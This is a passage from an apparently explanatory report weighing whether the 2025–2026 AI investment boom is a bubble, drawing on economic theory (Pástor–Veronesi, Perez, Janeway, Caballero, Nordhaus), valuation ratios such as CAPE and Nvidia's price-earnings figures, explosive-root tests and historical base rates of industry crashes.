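The evidence that demand for computing power exceeds supply is stronger. In November 2025 Nvidia said that cloud companies had sold out of its chips. Huang dismissed talk of a bubble and said the construction would last "many years to come", because the world was replacing its computers with machines suited to AI. Nvidia's executives are not a reliable source on whether customers will profit from the chips, but they know whether customers are ordering them. A year later Anthropic was still paying high prices for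 computing power at short notice, which a company does only when it cannot get enough elsewhere.

Investors briefly made the same distinction on the day Huang resigned. Nvidia fell 4.3%, but its rivals AMD and Broadcom each rose more than 5%. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, told Xinhua that buyers would switch suppliers if Nvidia lost its lead, and that "the demand for the chips is not going down". But chip shares as a whole then fell sharply.

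The Next Web contrasts hyperscalers with the telecom companies that built fibre networks for customers they hoped to find. Hyperscalers use much of their new capacity themselves, charge others by usage, and hold large signed contracts. But a few model developers account for much of that future business, so the contracts' value depends heavily on whether those developers can pay.

### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

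Defenders can also point to outsiders' record of underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and writes a newsletter about advanced AI, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened, and included his own mistakes.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
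| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
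| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI more than the experts did. Todd had given the mathematical result only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the result in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

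Todd's comparison is strong evidence against the view that AI's abilities are mostly hype, but weaker evidence about investments. Nearly all the forecasts he scored concern what AI can do or how much customers pay for it, and none concerns profit. Todd also thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may be too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

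A share price depends on how results compare with what buyers expected, and buyers may have expected much more than the superforecasters did. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months took six to eighteen. OpenAI was reportedly missing its own revenue target in December 2026, even though the industry had beaten outsiders' forecasts. A company that orders computing power to match its own target can run short of money even if it beats the sceptics' forecasts. The cloud company Nebius reported sharply higher revenue on 12 November, but its shares fell 17%.

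### How uncertainty can justify a high price

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, offered a theory that defenders can use. In a 2006 paper they asked whether there had been a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s and answered "not necessarily", arguing that uncertainty about growth raises the value of a share.

The growth formula P = D/(r − g) shows why. Suppose next year's payment is 1 and investors require a 10% return. If they are certain of 6% growth, the share is worth 1/0.04 = 25. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 4% or 8%, which still averages 6%. The share is worth 16.7 in the first case and 50 in the second, so a fair price is

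(16.7 + 50)/2 = 33

Uncertainty about growth has added a third to the price, because fast growth adds far more value than slow growth takes away. The price then halves to 16.7 if investors learn that growth will be 4%, or rises by half if they learn that it will be 8%, and nobody could have predicted which would happen.

Less dramatic news can also lower the price. If the chance of 8% growth falls from 50% to 30%, the price drops 20%, to 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 16.7 = 26.7. The Nasdaq 100's largest fall from its October record was about the same size.

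Uncertainty raises a company's price most when investors accept low returns. If they require 12% instead of 10%, the same uncertainty adds only an eighth to the price. Rising interest rates therefore hurt companies with uncertain prospects in two ways, by reducing the value of their future payments and by shrinking the amount that uncertainty adds to their price.

In a 2009 paper, Pástor and Veronesi explained why share prices might fall even if a new technology succeeds. While few businesses use the technology, its risks barely affect investors who own many different shares. Once the whole economy relies on it, its failure would hurt all their shares at once, so they demand a higher return and pay less for shares. The resulting rise and fall looks like a bubble in hindsight. Pástor and Veronesi found support for this pattern in American railways before the Civil War and in the internet boom.

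The theory shows that a high price can be rational, but it doesn't show that any particular price is. Nobody can observe how uncertain growth is, and a small change in that uncertainty can change the price a lot. If the two possible growth rates are 3% and 9% instead of 4% and 8%, the average is still 6% but the price rises from 33 to 57. A defender can therefore justify almost any price by widening the range. Pástor and Veronesi tried to limit this by checking that the uncertainty they needed would also produce price swings as large as the Nasdaq's. They judged that level of uncertainty high but plausible. But large swings would also appear if mood were driving prices, as in Shiller's model.

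The theory cannot explain some dot-com prices. Investors paid more for a Palm share than it would have cost them to get one by buying 3Com stock. Uncertainty about Palm's growth cannot explain that gap, because both routes led to the same share. The argument is also harder to apply to many rivals at once. Each of ten AI companies might have a small chance of dominating the market, but if buyers price each as a likely winner, the prices together are too high.

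Uncertainty does not help lenders either. A shareholder's gains have no upper limit if growth is fast, while a lender receives only the agreed interest and repayment. If AI companies pay for more of their data centres with debt, this theory can justify less of the boom.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

- **Prices.** Sceptics think current share prices need growth that few large companies have ever sustained. Defenders think recent profit growth supports them.
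- **Demand.** Burry expects orders to fall when the present phase of training ends. Nvidia expects the replacement of older computers to take many years.
- **Revenue and the life of chips.** The spending pays off only if customers outside the industry spend enough before the chips become obsolete. Burry expects that to happen to newer chips by 2028, while defenders expect them to keep earning for longer.
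- **Funding.** Sceptics think that suppliers' investments and borrowed money create much of the demand. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's planned investments were a tiny percentage of its revenue.
- **Winners.** Defenders expect today's leaders to keep their high profits. Grantham expects competition between them to pass most of the gains to customers.

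## The view that a bubble can ruin investors and still benefit society

Some people expect many AI investors to lose money but see no reason to stop building, because the money those investors lose pays for something that everyone else will go on using. Economic historians developed this argument long before ChatGPT, and in 2025 some of the people with the most to gain from the AI boom adopted it.

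### Perez: installation, crash, deployment

The best-known version of this view comes from Carlota Perez, an economist who studies the history of technology, in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) lists five technological revolutions since 1771, each with a bubble partway through.

| Start | Technologies | Bubble | Crash | Years from start to crash |
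|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Mechanised industry, canals | Canal mania | 1793 | 22 |
| 1829 | Steam, railways | Railway mania | 1847 | 18 |
| 1875 | Steel, heavy engineering | Overseas railways, ports and telegraphs | 1890–93 | 15–18 |
| 1908 | Cars, oil, mass production | The 1920s boom | 1929 | 21 |
| 1971 | Computers, the internet | Internet mania, then the 2000s credit boom | 2000 and 2007–08 | 29 and 36–37 |

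Perez calls the years before the crash the installation period. Established companies and institutions resist a new technology, but investors can move money out of the old industries quickly, and early successes attract more money than the good projects can use. Investors then buy mainly to resell, as in the stage Kindleberger calls euphoria, and prices no longer reflect profits. In the deployment period after the crash, which lasts two or three decades, the technology spreads through the whole economy, and producers rather than financiers control investment.

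In this account, speculators matter because they fund infrastructure early. A railway network earns little until it covers most of a country, so it needs a great deal of money years before it makes a profit. An investor who wants dividends has good reason to wait, but a speculator who expects to sell the shares next year will fund the network now, because it doesn't matter to them when it becomes profitable. In 1847, railways took about 7% of Britain's national income and nearly 55% of its fixed investment.

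Perez thinks the good years come only after governments restrain finance, and she argues that they failed to do so after 2000 because the losses fell mostly on Nasdaq shares and the recession was short. Low interest rates then helped feed a larger bubble in housing and credit.

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as part of the computer revolution and compares it with plastics, which transformed many industries midway through the age of mass production. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in an Irish Times column (2025). She also feared that a burst AI bubble could cause "gigantic instability", because world debt is more than three times annual output.

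Her sequence is a poor guide to timing, though her argument about infrastructure does not depend on the dates. In 2009 she described the crashes of 2000 and 2007–08 as together marking the end of installation, so if AI belongs to the same revolution, a third bubble has come when deployment should be under way. If AI is a new revolution that began with ChatGPT in 2022, the shortest gap in the table would put its crash in 2037. Five cases, with dates a historian chose afterwards, cannot settle which reading is right.

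### Waste, coordination and a race against disappointment

William Janeway, a venture capitalist and Cambridge economist, places more emphasis on waste. In his account, governments pay for early research, speculators pay to turn it into commercial networks, and neither can calculate the return in advance. He said in a lecture published by LSE (2012) that the prime virtue of a market economy in this process is "the ability to tolerate unavoidable waste".

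Suppose twenty ventures cost 10 each, nineteen fail, and the survivor is worth 500 to society, of which its owners keep 100. The investors spend 200 and get back 100, but society as a whole, investors included, is 300 better off. Nobody could have saved the 190 spent on failures without knowing beforehand which venture would work.

Janeway (2025) does not defend every bubble. He argues that the 2000 crash did modest damage because speculation was mainly in shares and overall borrowing was limited. Telecom companies did borrow enough to ruin their bondholders, but their defaults did not bring down the banks. He saw signs of a more dangerous, debt-funded boom in AI, such as a debt package of about $38 billion for the software and cloud company Oracle. His claim that the companies that built the railways, power grids and fibre networks all went bust is too strong. Most of Britain's main railway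 companies survived 1847, though their shareholders lost heavily.

Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, in their 2024 book *Boom*, see bubbles as a way for people to coordinate. Suppose five companies make chips, electricity, data centres, models and applications. Each must spend 100 to build, and earns 150 if the other four also build and nothing otherwise. If each company thinks every other one is 90% likely to build, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Investing then returns 98 on average, less than the 100 spent, so nobody invests. If shared excitement raises each company's estimate from 90% to 95%, the chance that all four build rises to 81%, the average return becomes 122, and all five build.

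Hobart and Huber distinguish these "inflection bubbles" from damaging ones such as the mortgage bubble of the 2000s, according to Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*. *Are We Under-Bubbled?* in The New Atlantis notes that they are partners at Anomaly, a technology investment firm. They therefore stand to gain from enthusiasm for technology.

A review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor (2024) called their claim "somewhat true", partly because they redefine "bubble". The criticism is fair, because their examples include the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which governments paid for and which had no share price to inflate. Those cases are good evidence that shared belief can get difficult things built, but not that overpriced shares are a good way to create that belief.

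*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) comes closest to proving that an overpriced boom can leave lasting gains, and also shows when it will not. Its model economy can settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital and one with a great deal. In the second state, most of the income from AI capital goes to owners who save heavily, which keeps interest rates low enough to maintain the larger stock. The economy never moves from the first state to the second if investors price everything correctly, but investors who overestimate returns push it toward the second because high share prices lead companies to build more.

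Their optimism fades as returns disappoint. If x₀ is the extra yearly return that investors first imagine and h is how fast they learn, their belief after t years is

x = x₀/(1 + ht)

An investor who starts by imagining an extra 6% and learns at a rate of h = 0.5 believes in only 2% after four years, while one who starts at 4% and learns at a rate of 0.1 believes in 2.9%. How long the mistake lasts therefore matters as much as its size. If companies install enough capital before the belief runs out, that capital remains after share prices fall. Otherwise, the economy gradually returns to where it began.

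In this model, workers gain from a successful boom because wages rise, even though labour's share of income falls. The people who financed the boom bear the loss when share prices fall. Caballero did not fit the model to data, so it cannot show whether companies had built enough by the time AI shares fell in November 2026.

### Bezos and Altman

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, made a popular version of this argument at a conference in Turin on 3 October 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *AI in an 'industrial bubble' but will benefit society, says Bezos* (2025) reported that he called AI "a kind of industrial bubble" in which investors were giving teams of six people a couple of billion dollars with no product. He contrasted it with the banking crisis of 2008, which he called simply bad. His examples of good bubbles were fibre and the biotech boom of the 1990s, which left behind life-saving drugs,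 and he expected AI's benefits to society to be "gigantic", according to Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as 'good' kind of bubble*.

Bezos is Amazon's executive chair and had invested his own money in generative AI. Six weeks after the speech he became joint head of Project Prometheus, a new AI company with $6.2 billion in funding.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told reporters that August he thought investors as a whole were overexcited, Fortune (2025) reported. He compared the mood with the dot-com years and called the valuations of some three-person start-ups "insane". "Someone is going to lose a phenomenal amount of money," he said, adding that many others would make a phenomenal amount. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, agreed the next month that AI was in a bubble.

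When Altman made these remarks, OpenAI was negotiating a sale of existing shares at a valuation of $500 billion and planned to spend trillions on data centres, according to Ars Technica's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?*. The tiny start-ups he mentioned compete with OpenAI for staff and money. His admission that investors were overexcited deserves some weight, because it could have hurt his own share sale. The promise that society will gain anyway deserves less, since Altman and Bezos both benefit if investors and governments believe it.

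### What happened to the fibre

The optical fibre boom of the late 1990s is the usual example of a useful bubble, and its later history mostly supports the argument. In 2003 the state-backed Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which valued the whole company at about $400 million, a thirtieth of what it had owed when it failed. In 2004 the Indian carrier VSNL agreed to pay $130 million for the undersea network that had cost the American conglomerate Tyco more than $2 billion.

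An owner who wants a 10% return needs $200 million a year from a network that cost $2 billion, but only $13 million if the same network cost $130 million. The new owners could therefore charge prices that would have bankrupted the builders. By 2005 Google was advertising for staff to negotiate purchases of dark fibre. It bought the video site YouTube in 2006, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Cheap undersea capacity also helped Indian companies sell software and call-centre services to the United States.

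Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* claims that companies were fully using the excess fibre by 2010, which is doubtful. If traffic grew 50% a year from 2002, it rose about 26-fold in eight years, enough to fill a network that was 4% in use at its original capacity. But better equipment meanwhile let each strand carry far more. The cheap fibre also did not help with the last mile, and phone and cable companies paid for most fast home connections after the crash.

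### How little innovators keep

Investors and society can fare differently because innovators keep little of the value they create. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated in a 2004 paper that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

Nordhaus compared productivity with prices and profits across the economy outside farming. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep its price and earn more profit, or competition can force the price down. If companies had kept most of the gains, profit margins would have widened as productivity rose, but they hardly did. He estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and that this share shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

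Suppose an innovation is worth 100 a year to society forever and the discount rate is 9% a year. Its total value is 100/0.09, or about 1,110. The innovator receives 7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. Those payments are worth 7/(0.09 + 0.20), or about 24, which is 2.2% of the total.

*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for separate industries and still found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the value they created. Many internet investors made a mistake like the one in the title. An alchemist who learns to make gold expects to get rich at today's price, but the price falls once everyone knows the trick.

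The 2.2% is an average, and a few companies, such as Facebook, have kept a much larger share. It also counts only profits above the normal return on capital. Investors can earn an ordinary return and still keep a tiny share of the total value, so the figure does not prove that useful networks would not be built without a mania.

### The costs that investors do not bear

Critics object that the losses extend beyond investors. In response to Bezos, Altman, Hobart and Huber, The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* argues that booms may speed up a technology but also bring painful busts. The worst case in Perez's own table is the 1929 crash, which was followed by the Great Depression and a world war before the golden age she dates from 1945.

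Janeway replies that the severity of a bust depends on debt, not on the technology. This defends the AI boom only if shares and companies' own cash fund most of it. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?* argues that AI has both a stock market bubble and a credit bubble, and that the credit bubble is more dangerous because its end would set off a chain of defaults. Bezos's distinction between industrial and banking bubbles does not support this defence, since one boom can be both.

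A mania can misdirect talent too. Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray followed skilled French workers who took their first jobs in information technology during the late 1990s. Fifteen years later, these workers earned less than similar people who had started in other fields, because their skills had quickly become outdated. A mania also draws engineers, electricity and construction workers away from other uses, and the resulting losses don't appear in anyone's accounts.

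Critics can also argue that the useful technology would have arrived without the mania. The web came from CERN, a public physics laboratory, and one of the first popular browsers came from the University of Illinois. In 1999 Microsoft added a feature to its own browser that let a page fetch new data without reloading, which later made it possible to run serious software inside a browser. Stratechery attributes the feature to Microsoft's need to beat Netscape. The mania had made Netscape a serious rival, but Microsoft paid for the work out of ordinary profits.

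If the mania only got the networks built sooner, its benefit is smaller than its defenders suggest. A network worth $20 billion a year to its users is worth $100 billion more, before discounting, if it arrives five years early. The benefit to compare with the waste is that $100 billion, not the network's whole value. Hobart and Huber would answer that some projects never start unless many people believe in them at once, though nobody can test how many projects of the 1990s were of that kind.

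J. Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, thinks only half of the AI boom resembles earlier productive bubbles (*Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, 2025). He expects users to gain a great deal from cheap access to information even if many investors lose money. But he also expects companies to make money from AI by capturing people's attention in new ways, so some of what users receive may be bad for them. Like Perez, he thinks much depends on policy.

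### What would be left of the AI boom

Fibre lasts for decades, whereas AI chips may be worth little after a few years. Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion, of which $30 billion goes on chips that last five years and $20 billion on buildings and power equipment that last twenty-five. If these assets lose value evenly over their lives, $16 billion, or 32% of the original value, remains after five years. A fibre network that cost the same and lasted twenty-five years would still have 80% of its value.

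Others could use the buildings and power lines, particularly where a new grid connection takes years to obtain. Anyone who has downloaded a published model can keep running it after its developer fails, although newer models soon overtake it. Training methods and engineers' experience will probably stay useful longer than the models.

Cheap chips from a bankrupt data centre would also help the next owner, but only briefly. This weakens the comparison, because Janeway's examples show that people can take decades to find the best use of a new network. Montgomery Ward started selling by mail order in 1872, 44 years after the United States began its first railway, and Amazon was founded in 1994, 22 years after the first demonstration of the internet's forerunner. AI has found paying customers much faster, which is its defenders' best reply.

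Faster ageing of equipment also weakens Caballero's case for a lasting legacy. In his model, the yearly cost of holding capital is its depreciation plus the return that investors require. If investors want 6%, equipment that loses 10% of its value a year must earn 16% a year to be worth replacing, and equipment that loses 25% must earn 31%. If equipment ages fast enough, the economy cannot maintain the larger stock, however much companies build before share prices fall.

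## Are prices out of line with earnings?

The usual valuation ratios conflicted after share prices fell in November 2026. Nvidia was cheaper relative to its earnings than at almost any time in the previous decade, while the latest available readings for the US market as a whole were higher than at any time outside the dot-com years. Each ratio measures something different, and some have a much better record than others.

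### Cisco in 2000 and Nvidia in 2026

A trailing price-earnings ratio divides the share price by profit per share over the last four quarters, and a forward ratio divides it by the profit per share that analysts expect. Cisco's trailing ratio passed 200 in 2000, while Nvidia's was below 50 in January 2026, according to *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026). Nvidia's profits then grew faster than its share price. When the shares reached their record in early October, the ratio was 30 according to *Jensen Huang’s downfall cut Nvidia’s P/E by a third* (Tully, 2026) and 34 according to *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings* (Phillips, 2026).

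Nvidia's shares closed at $125.53 on 20 November, or 15 times trailing earnings. Phillips calls that the lowest ratio since at least 2014, compared with a median of 45 over the same years. The price partly recovered after Huang's return. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Fiscal 2028 Earnings Multiple Drops to About 9.2 Times* (2026), published on 4 December, uses earnings forecasts of about $16.40 a share for the financial year ending in January 2028. At 9.2 times those forecasts, the price would be about $150, or 18 times the $8.39 a share that Nvidia earned over the last four quarters.

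The table shows the profit growth a buyer needs at each of these ratios. It uses Phillips's assumptions that the buyer wants a return of 10% a year for five years and that other investors will then pay 20 times earnings. Profit per share must therefore grow by a factor of (ratio × 1.1⁵)/20 over those five years.

| Share and date | Trailing ratio | Growth in profit needed over five years | Per year |
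|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2000 | 200 | 16-fold | 74% |
| Nvidia, October 2026 record | 34 | 2.7-fold | 22% |
| Nvidia, 4 December 2026 | about 18 | 1.4-fold | 8% |
| Nvidia, 20 November 2026 | 15 | 1.2-fold | 4% |

Dividends and share buybacks would slightly lower the growth needed to justify these share prices. Even at its October record, Nvidia needed far less growth than Cisco's buyers were counting on, so Burry's comparison of the two companies is weak on this measure.

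Cisco's shares did not close above their March 2000 high until December 2025, mostly because their price in 2000 was so high relative to earnings. If investors pay 200 times earnings for a share and later value it at 30 times, profit per share must grow almost sevenfold just to keep the price level, which takes about 25 years at 8% a year. Even if the company does well throughout, investors who bought at 200 times earnings earn only dividends over that period.

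Forward price-to-earnings ratios for technology shares as a group were also lower than in 2000, even before November. The Daily Upside puts the Nasdaq 100's ratio at 60 in 2000 and 32 in 2026, and The Next Web puts the technology sector's at 50 and about 30.

Forward ratios can mislead because the forecasts come from people living through the same boom. Nvidia's ratio of 9.2 is based on a forecast that profit will almost double in little more than a year, and without that growth the ratio is 18. Such forecasts can go wrong quickly. In late 2000 Cisco's managers still expected sales to grow by at least half in the coming year, but quarterly sales fell about 30% between January and April 2001, and Cisco lost money that financial year.

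There are also doubts about the profits Nvidia already reports. Tully thinks the market was probably right to lower Nvidia's share price when Huang left. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of its chips. An executive at one of its customers attributes this to Nvidia's best products being 18 to 24 months ahead of its rivals'. Several customers are designing their own chips to avoid Nvidia's prices. Phillips also cites a Reuters report that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, are examining Nvidia's accounting. Huang's return resolved only one of these concerns.

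### Ten years of profits

Robert Shiller designed the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, CAPE, to avoid judging a price by one unusually good or bad year. It divides the price of the S&P 500 by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. CAPE reached 44.2 in late 1999, and on 9 September 2026 it stood at 40.3, its highest since then, according to *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026).

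Ten-year average profits hardly change in a few months, so when the index falls, CAPE falls by almost the same percentage. If the S&P 500 were 10% below its September level, CAPE would be about 36, still above its 1929 peak of roughly 33. The November falls therefore did little to make the whole market cheap.

CAPE has been a poor warning of crashes. It has been above its long-run average of about 17 in almost every month since the early 1990s, and an investor who waited for it to fall back to that average would have missed most of the gains since. Leger finds that it has little power to predict returns over one to five years but does better over longer periods. His model implies that the S&P 500 will return only 1.3% a year for the next sixteen years, which could happen without a crash. At that rate $100 would grow to $123, which would buy what $83 buys today if inflation averages 2.5%.

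Fast profit growth also raises CAPE, because the average includes years when profits were much lower. Suppose a market trades at 25 times last year's profits. Its CAPE is about 28 if profits have grown 3% a year after inflation, and about 37 if they have grown 10% a year. Defenders of current prices can fairly say that part of the rise in CAPE reflects real growth, but the dispute is over whether that growth will last.

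Interest rates matter too, because investors can buy bonds instead. In 2020 Shiller and two co-authors proposed the excess CAPE yield, which turns CAPE upside down to express profits as a percentage of the price and then subtracts the yield on a ten-year government bond after inflation:

Excess CAPE yield = 1/CAPE − real ten-year bond yield

In early 2000, the price-earnings ratio was 44.2, which is an earnings yield of 2.3%. Inflation-protected ten-year bonds paid about 4.3%, so the excess yield of stocks over bonds was about −2 percentage points. For 2026, the ratio is 40.3 and the earnings yield is 2.5%. The ten-year bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December. If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the bond's real yield is also about 2.5% and the excess yield is roughly zero. If they expect 3%, the excess yield is about half a percentage point.

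Shares were less overpriced against bonds than in 2000, but they offered almost no extra return for their extra risk unless profits grow quickly. At the end of 2021 CAPE was nearly as high, but inflation-protected bonds yielded about −1%, so the excess yield was more than 3.5%. Rising interest rates have since removed that extra yield. But the measure failed its first real test as a warning, because the S&P 500 lost a quarter of its value in 2022 even though the excess yield had looked comfortable.

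### Concentration and first-day gains

The ten largest companies made up about 27% of the S&P 500 at the dot-com peak and 36–40% in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web. The largest stocks made up a similar share of the US market in the 1930s and 1960s, according to the financial historian Paul Marsh, cited by Ren and Reinicke. Railways alone made up 63% of the US market in 1900, compared with 37% for technology at the end of 2024.

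Concentration is a better guide to how much a fall in prices would hurt investors than to whether one is coming. In January 2026 six AI-related companies made up almost 30% of the index, so a 40% fall in those six would take almost 12% off the savings of someone who owned the whole index, even if they had never chosen to bet on AI. Concentration can also look better because investors have lost money. If a company that makes up 8% of the index loses 48% of its value, as Nvidia had by 20 November, and nothing else moves, the share of the top ten drops from 40% to under 38%.

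First-day gains on newly listed shares measure how eager the public is to buy. The average US listing gained about 71% on its first day in 1999, compared with just under 20% for all listings since 1980. Anthropic's shares gained about 17% on their first day, far less than those of the dot-com company theglobe.com.

Average first-day returns on IPOs are still weak evidence. The 1999 average came from several hundred companies, many of them tiny, whereas today's equivalents mostly raise money privately and so have no first day of trading. The indicator therefore leaves out start-ups such as Thinking Machines Lab, which reached a valuation of $12 billion without a product.

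### A test for explosive prices

Some econometricians have tried to do without ratios and look for bubbles in the pattern of prices. The standard method comes from Phillips, Wu and Yu (2007), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*. Peter Phillips, the first of the three, is an econometrician at Yale. The method rests on one regression:

xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + φ₁Δxₜ₋₁ + … + φ_LΔxₜ₋_L + uₜ

Here xₜ is the log of the inflation-adjusted share price in month t, μ is a constant, the Δ terms are recent monthly changes, which account for short-run momentum, and uₜ is the unpredicted part in month t. The key coefficient, δ, measures how much of any past deviation carries over into the next month.

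If a price rises 10% above its fundamental value, the size of the gap 39 months later depends on δ. The gap almost vanishes if δ is 0.9, stays at 10% if δ is exactly 1 (a random walk), and grows to 40% if δ is 1.033. A value above 1 is called an explosive root. A rational bubble should produce one, since the resale part of the price has to keep growing.

A single test over a long period tends to miss a bubble that has burst, since the rise and fall together look like ordinary wandering. Phillips, Wu and Yu found no significant sign of explosiveness at the usual 5% level when they tested the whole period from 1973 to 2005. They therefore ran the regression on the first tenth of the data, then repeatedly added one month and ran it again until they reached the end. With this method, they found that Nasdaq prices became explosive in June 1995, while dividends never did. The evidence of explosive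 prices was strongest in February 2000 and had gone by August 2001. Their estimate of δ for Nasdaq prices in the 1990s was 1.033, with a 95% range of 1.016 to 1.050.

They inferred a bubble from this, but only by assuming that the return investors require stays constant. They showed in the same paper that a falling required return can make prices explosive without a bubble. Nasdaq companies also paid very small dividends, so dividends are a weak check on what investors expected to earn.

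Unlike most indicators, the method identified the dot-com boom, and it did so in June 1995, eighteen months before Greenspan's warning. But it was a very poor signal to sell. The Nasdaq was at about 930 that month and at 1,114 at the bottom of the crash in October 2002, so an investor who sold at the first signal would have done better by holding through the whole collapse.

Three groups have since applied versions of the test to AI shares, and they disagree.

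| Study | Period | Nasdaq index | Individual companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | December 2022 to January 2025 | Bubble | Six of the seven largest technology companies, all but Apple |
| Sarkar and Wells, standard test | 2022–2026 | Not reported | 11 of 12 companies, all but Tesla |
| Sarkar and Wells, adjusted for volatility | 2022–2026 (index from 2020) | None | 6 of 12: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir, Micron |
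| Chen and colleagues, adjusted for technology | 2020–2025 | None | Some signs for Tesla and Apple |

The conclusion that there is a bubble comes from *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025), which Peter Phillips again co-wrote. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation*, describes the exuberance as concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, object that the standard test assumes share prices have constant volatility. AI shares swing far more in some months than in others, so the test can wrongly indicate a bubble when volatility rises. Their version allows for changing volatility and uses separate thresholds for the start and end of an episode. It finds a bubble in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024, and bubbles in Alphabet, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron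 that began in autumn 2025 and had not ended when the data stopped in 2026.

The timing of Nvidia's price moves is a reason for caution about the test. The shares did not crash when the episode it detected in 2023–24 ended. They had reached $147 by November 2024 and peaked at $243 almost two years later, so that episode was not the rise that preceded the big fall.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that the test can mistake a rational response to new technology for a bubble. When a major new technology spreads, profits should grow unusually fast for some years and then slow down, and investors who correctly anticipate this will push prices up along an explosive path. In simulated markets of this kind, with no bubble, the most widely used form of the test reported a bubble in 93% of cases when applied to prices and in 100% when applied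 to the ratio of prices to dividends. The intended false-alarm rate was 5%.

To address this, they estimate how far productivity, patents and investment in information technology explain the Nasdaq's level, and test only the remainder. For the dot-com years, an early alarm in May 1996 disappears, but the remainder is still explosive from December 1999 to March 2000. The 1999–2000 result is fragile because it passes only the loosest of the usual significance thresholds and disappears under some other reasonable choices of data. For 2020–2025 they find no explosive remainder, and prices were on average about 17% below what the technology measures predicted.

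A bubble can raise the technology measures used to predict share prices. In Chen and colleagues' estimates for the AI era, a 10% rise in technology investment raises the Nasdaq's predicted level by about 23%. When enthusiastic investors fund data centres, that spending then counts as a reason for the high prices. The researchers accept this, and they treat failing to find a bubble as much weaker evidence than finding one.

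The tests add little to the case on either side. The three groups disagree even about Apple and Tesla, two of the most closely studied shares in the world, and all their data end before the price falls of November 2026.

### What happened after earlier run-ups

"Bubbles for Fama", by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, examines how often an industry's shares crash after soaring. It covers US industries from 1926 to 2014 and identifies 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years, which the paper counts as a crash.

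Crashes were more common after larger price rises. About one in five run-ups of at least 50% ended in a crash, compared with four in five run-ups of at least 150%.

Fama was still right that the average return after a run-up was not unusually low. The industries that did not crash often kept rising, which offset the losses of those that did. If 21 of 40 industries lose 40% each and the average return is zero, the other 19 must gain about 44% on average. Even the industries that crashed typically kept rising for about half a year after they met the study's definition of a run-up, gaining about 30%. Ren and Reinicke quote Michael Hartnett of Bank of America, who studied ten share bubbles since 1900 and warned investors against selling early because the last stretch is usually the steepest.

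Greenwood and his co-authors then compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. The ones that crashed tended to have more volatile prices and more sales of new shares. Their prices had been accelerating, and younger companies had gained disproportionately.

AI shares match this description only in part. SpaceX and Anthropic sold a record quantity of new shares in 2026, and volatility was very high by November. But most of the gains went to companies founded decades ago, such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The sector as a whole may not have met the study's entry condition. The Nasdaq 100 gained 130% in the three years to the end of 2025 while the S&P 500 gained 79%, a lead of about 50 points over a longer period than the study allowed. A narrower group of chip makers would come closer to meeting the condition, and Nvidia's 48% fall exceeded the study's threshold for a crash.

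According to the study, which gives the best available base rate, roughly half of industries that rise that far go on to crash. Wang and Chen cite it as evidence that steep run-ups raise the risk of a crash without necessarily lowering the average return. But the estimate is based on 40 cases, several of which happened at the same time.

### The Goldfarb–Kirsch checklist

For *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland compared 58 technologies, some that had produced bubbles, such as aircraft and broadcast radio, and others that had not, such as lasers and FM radio. They identified four conditions that make a bubble likely, none of which involves prices.

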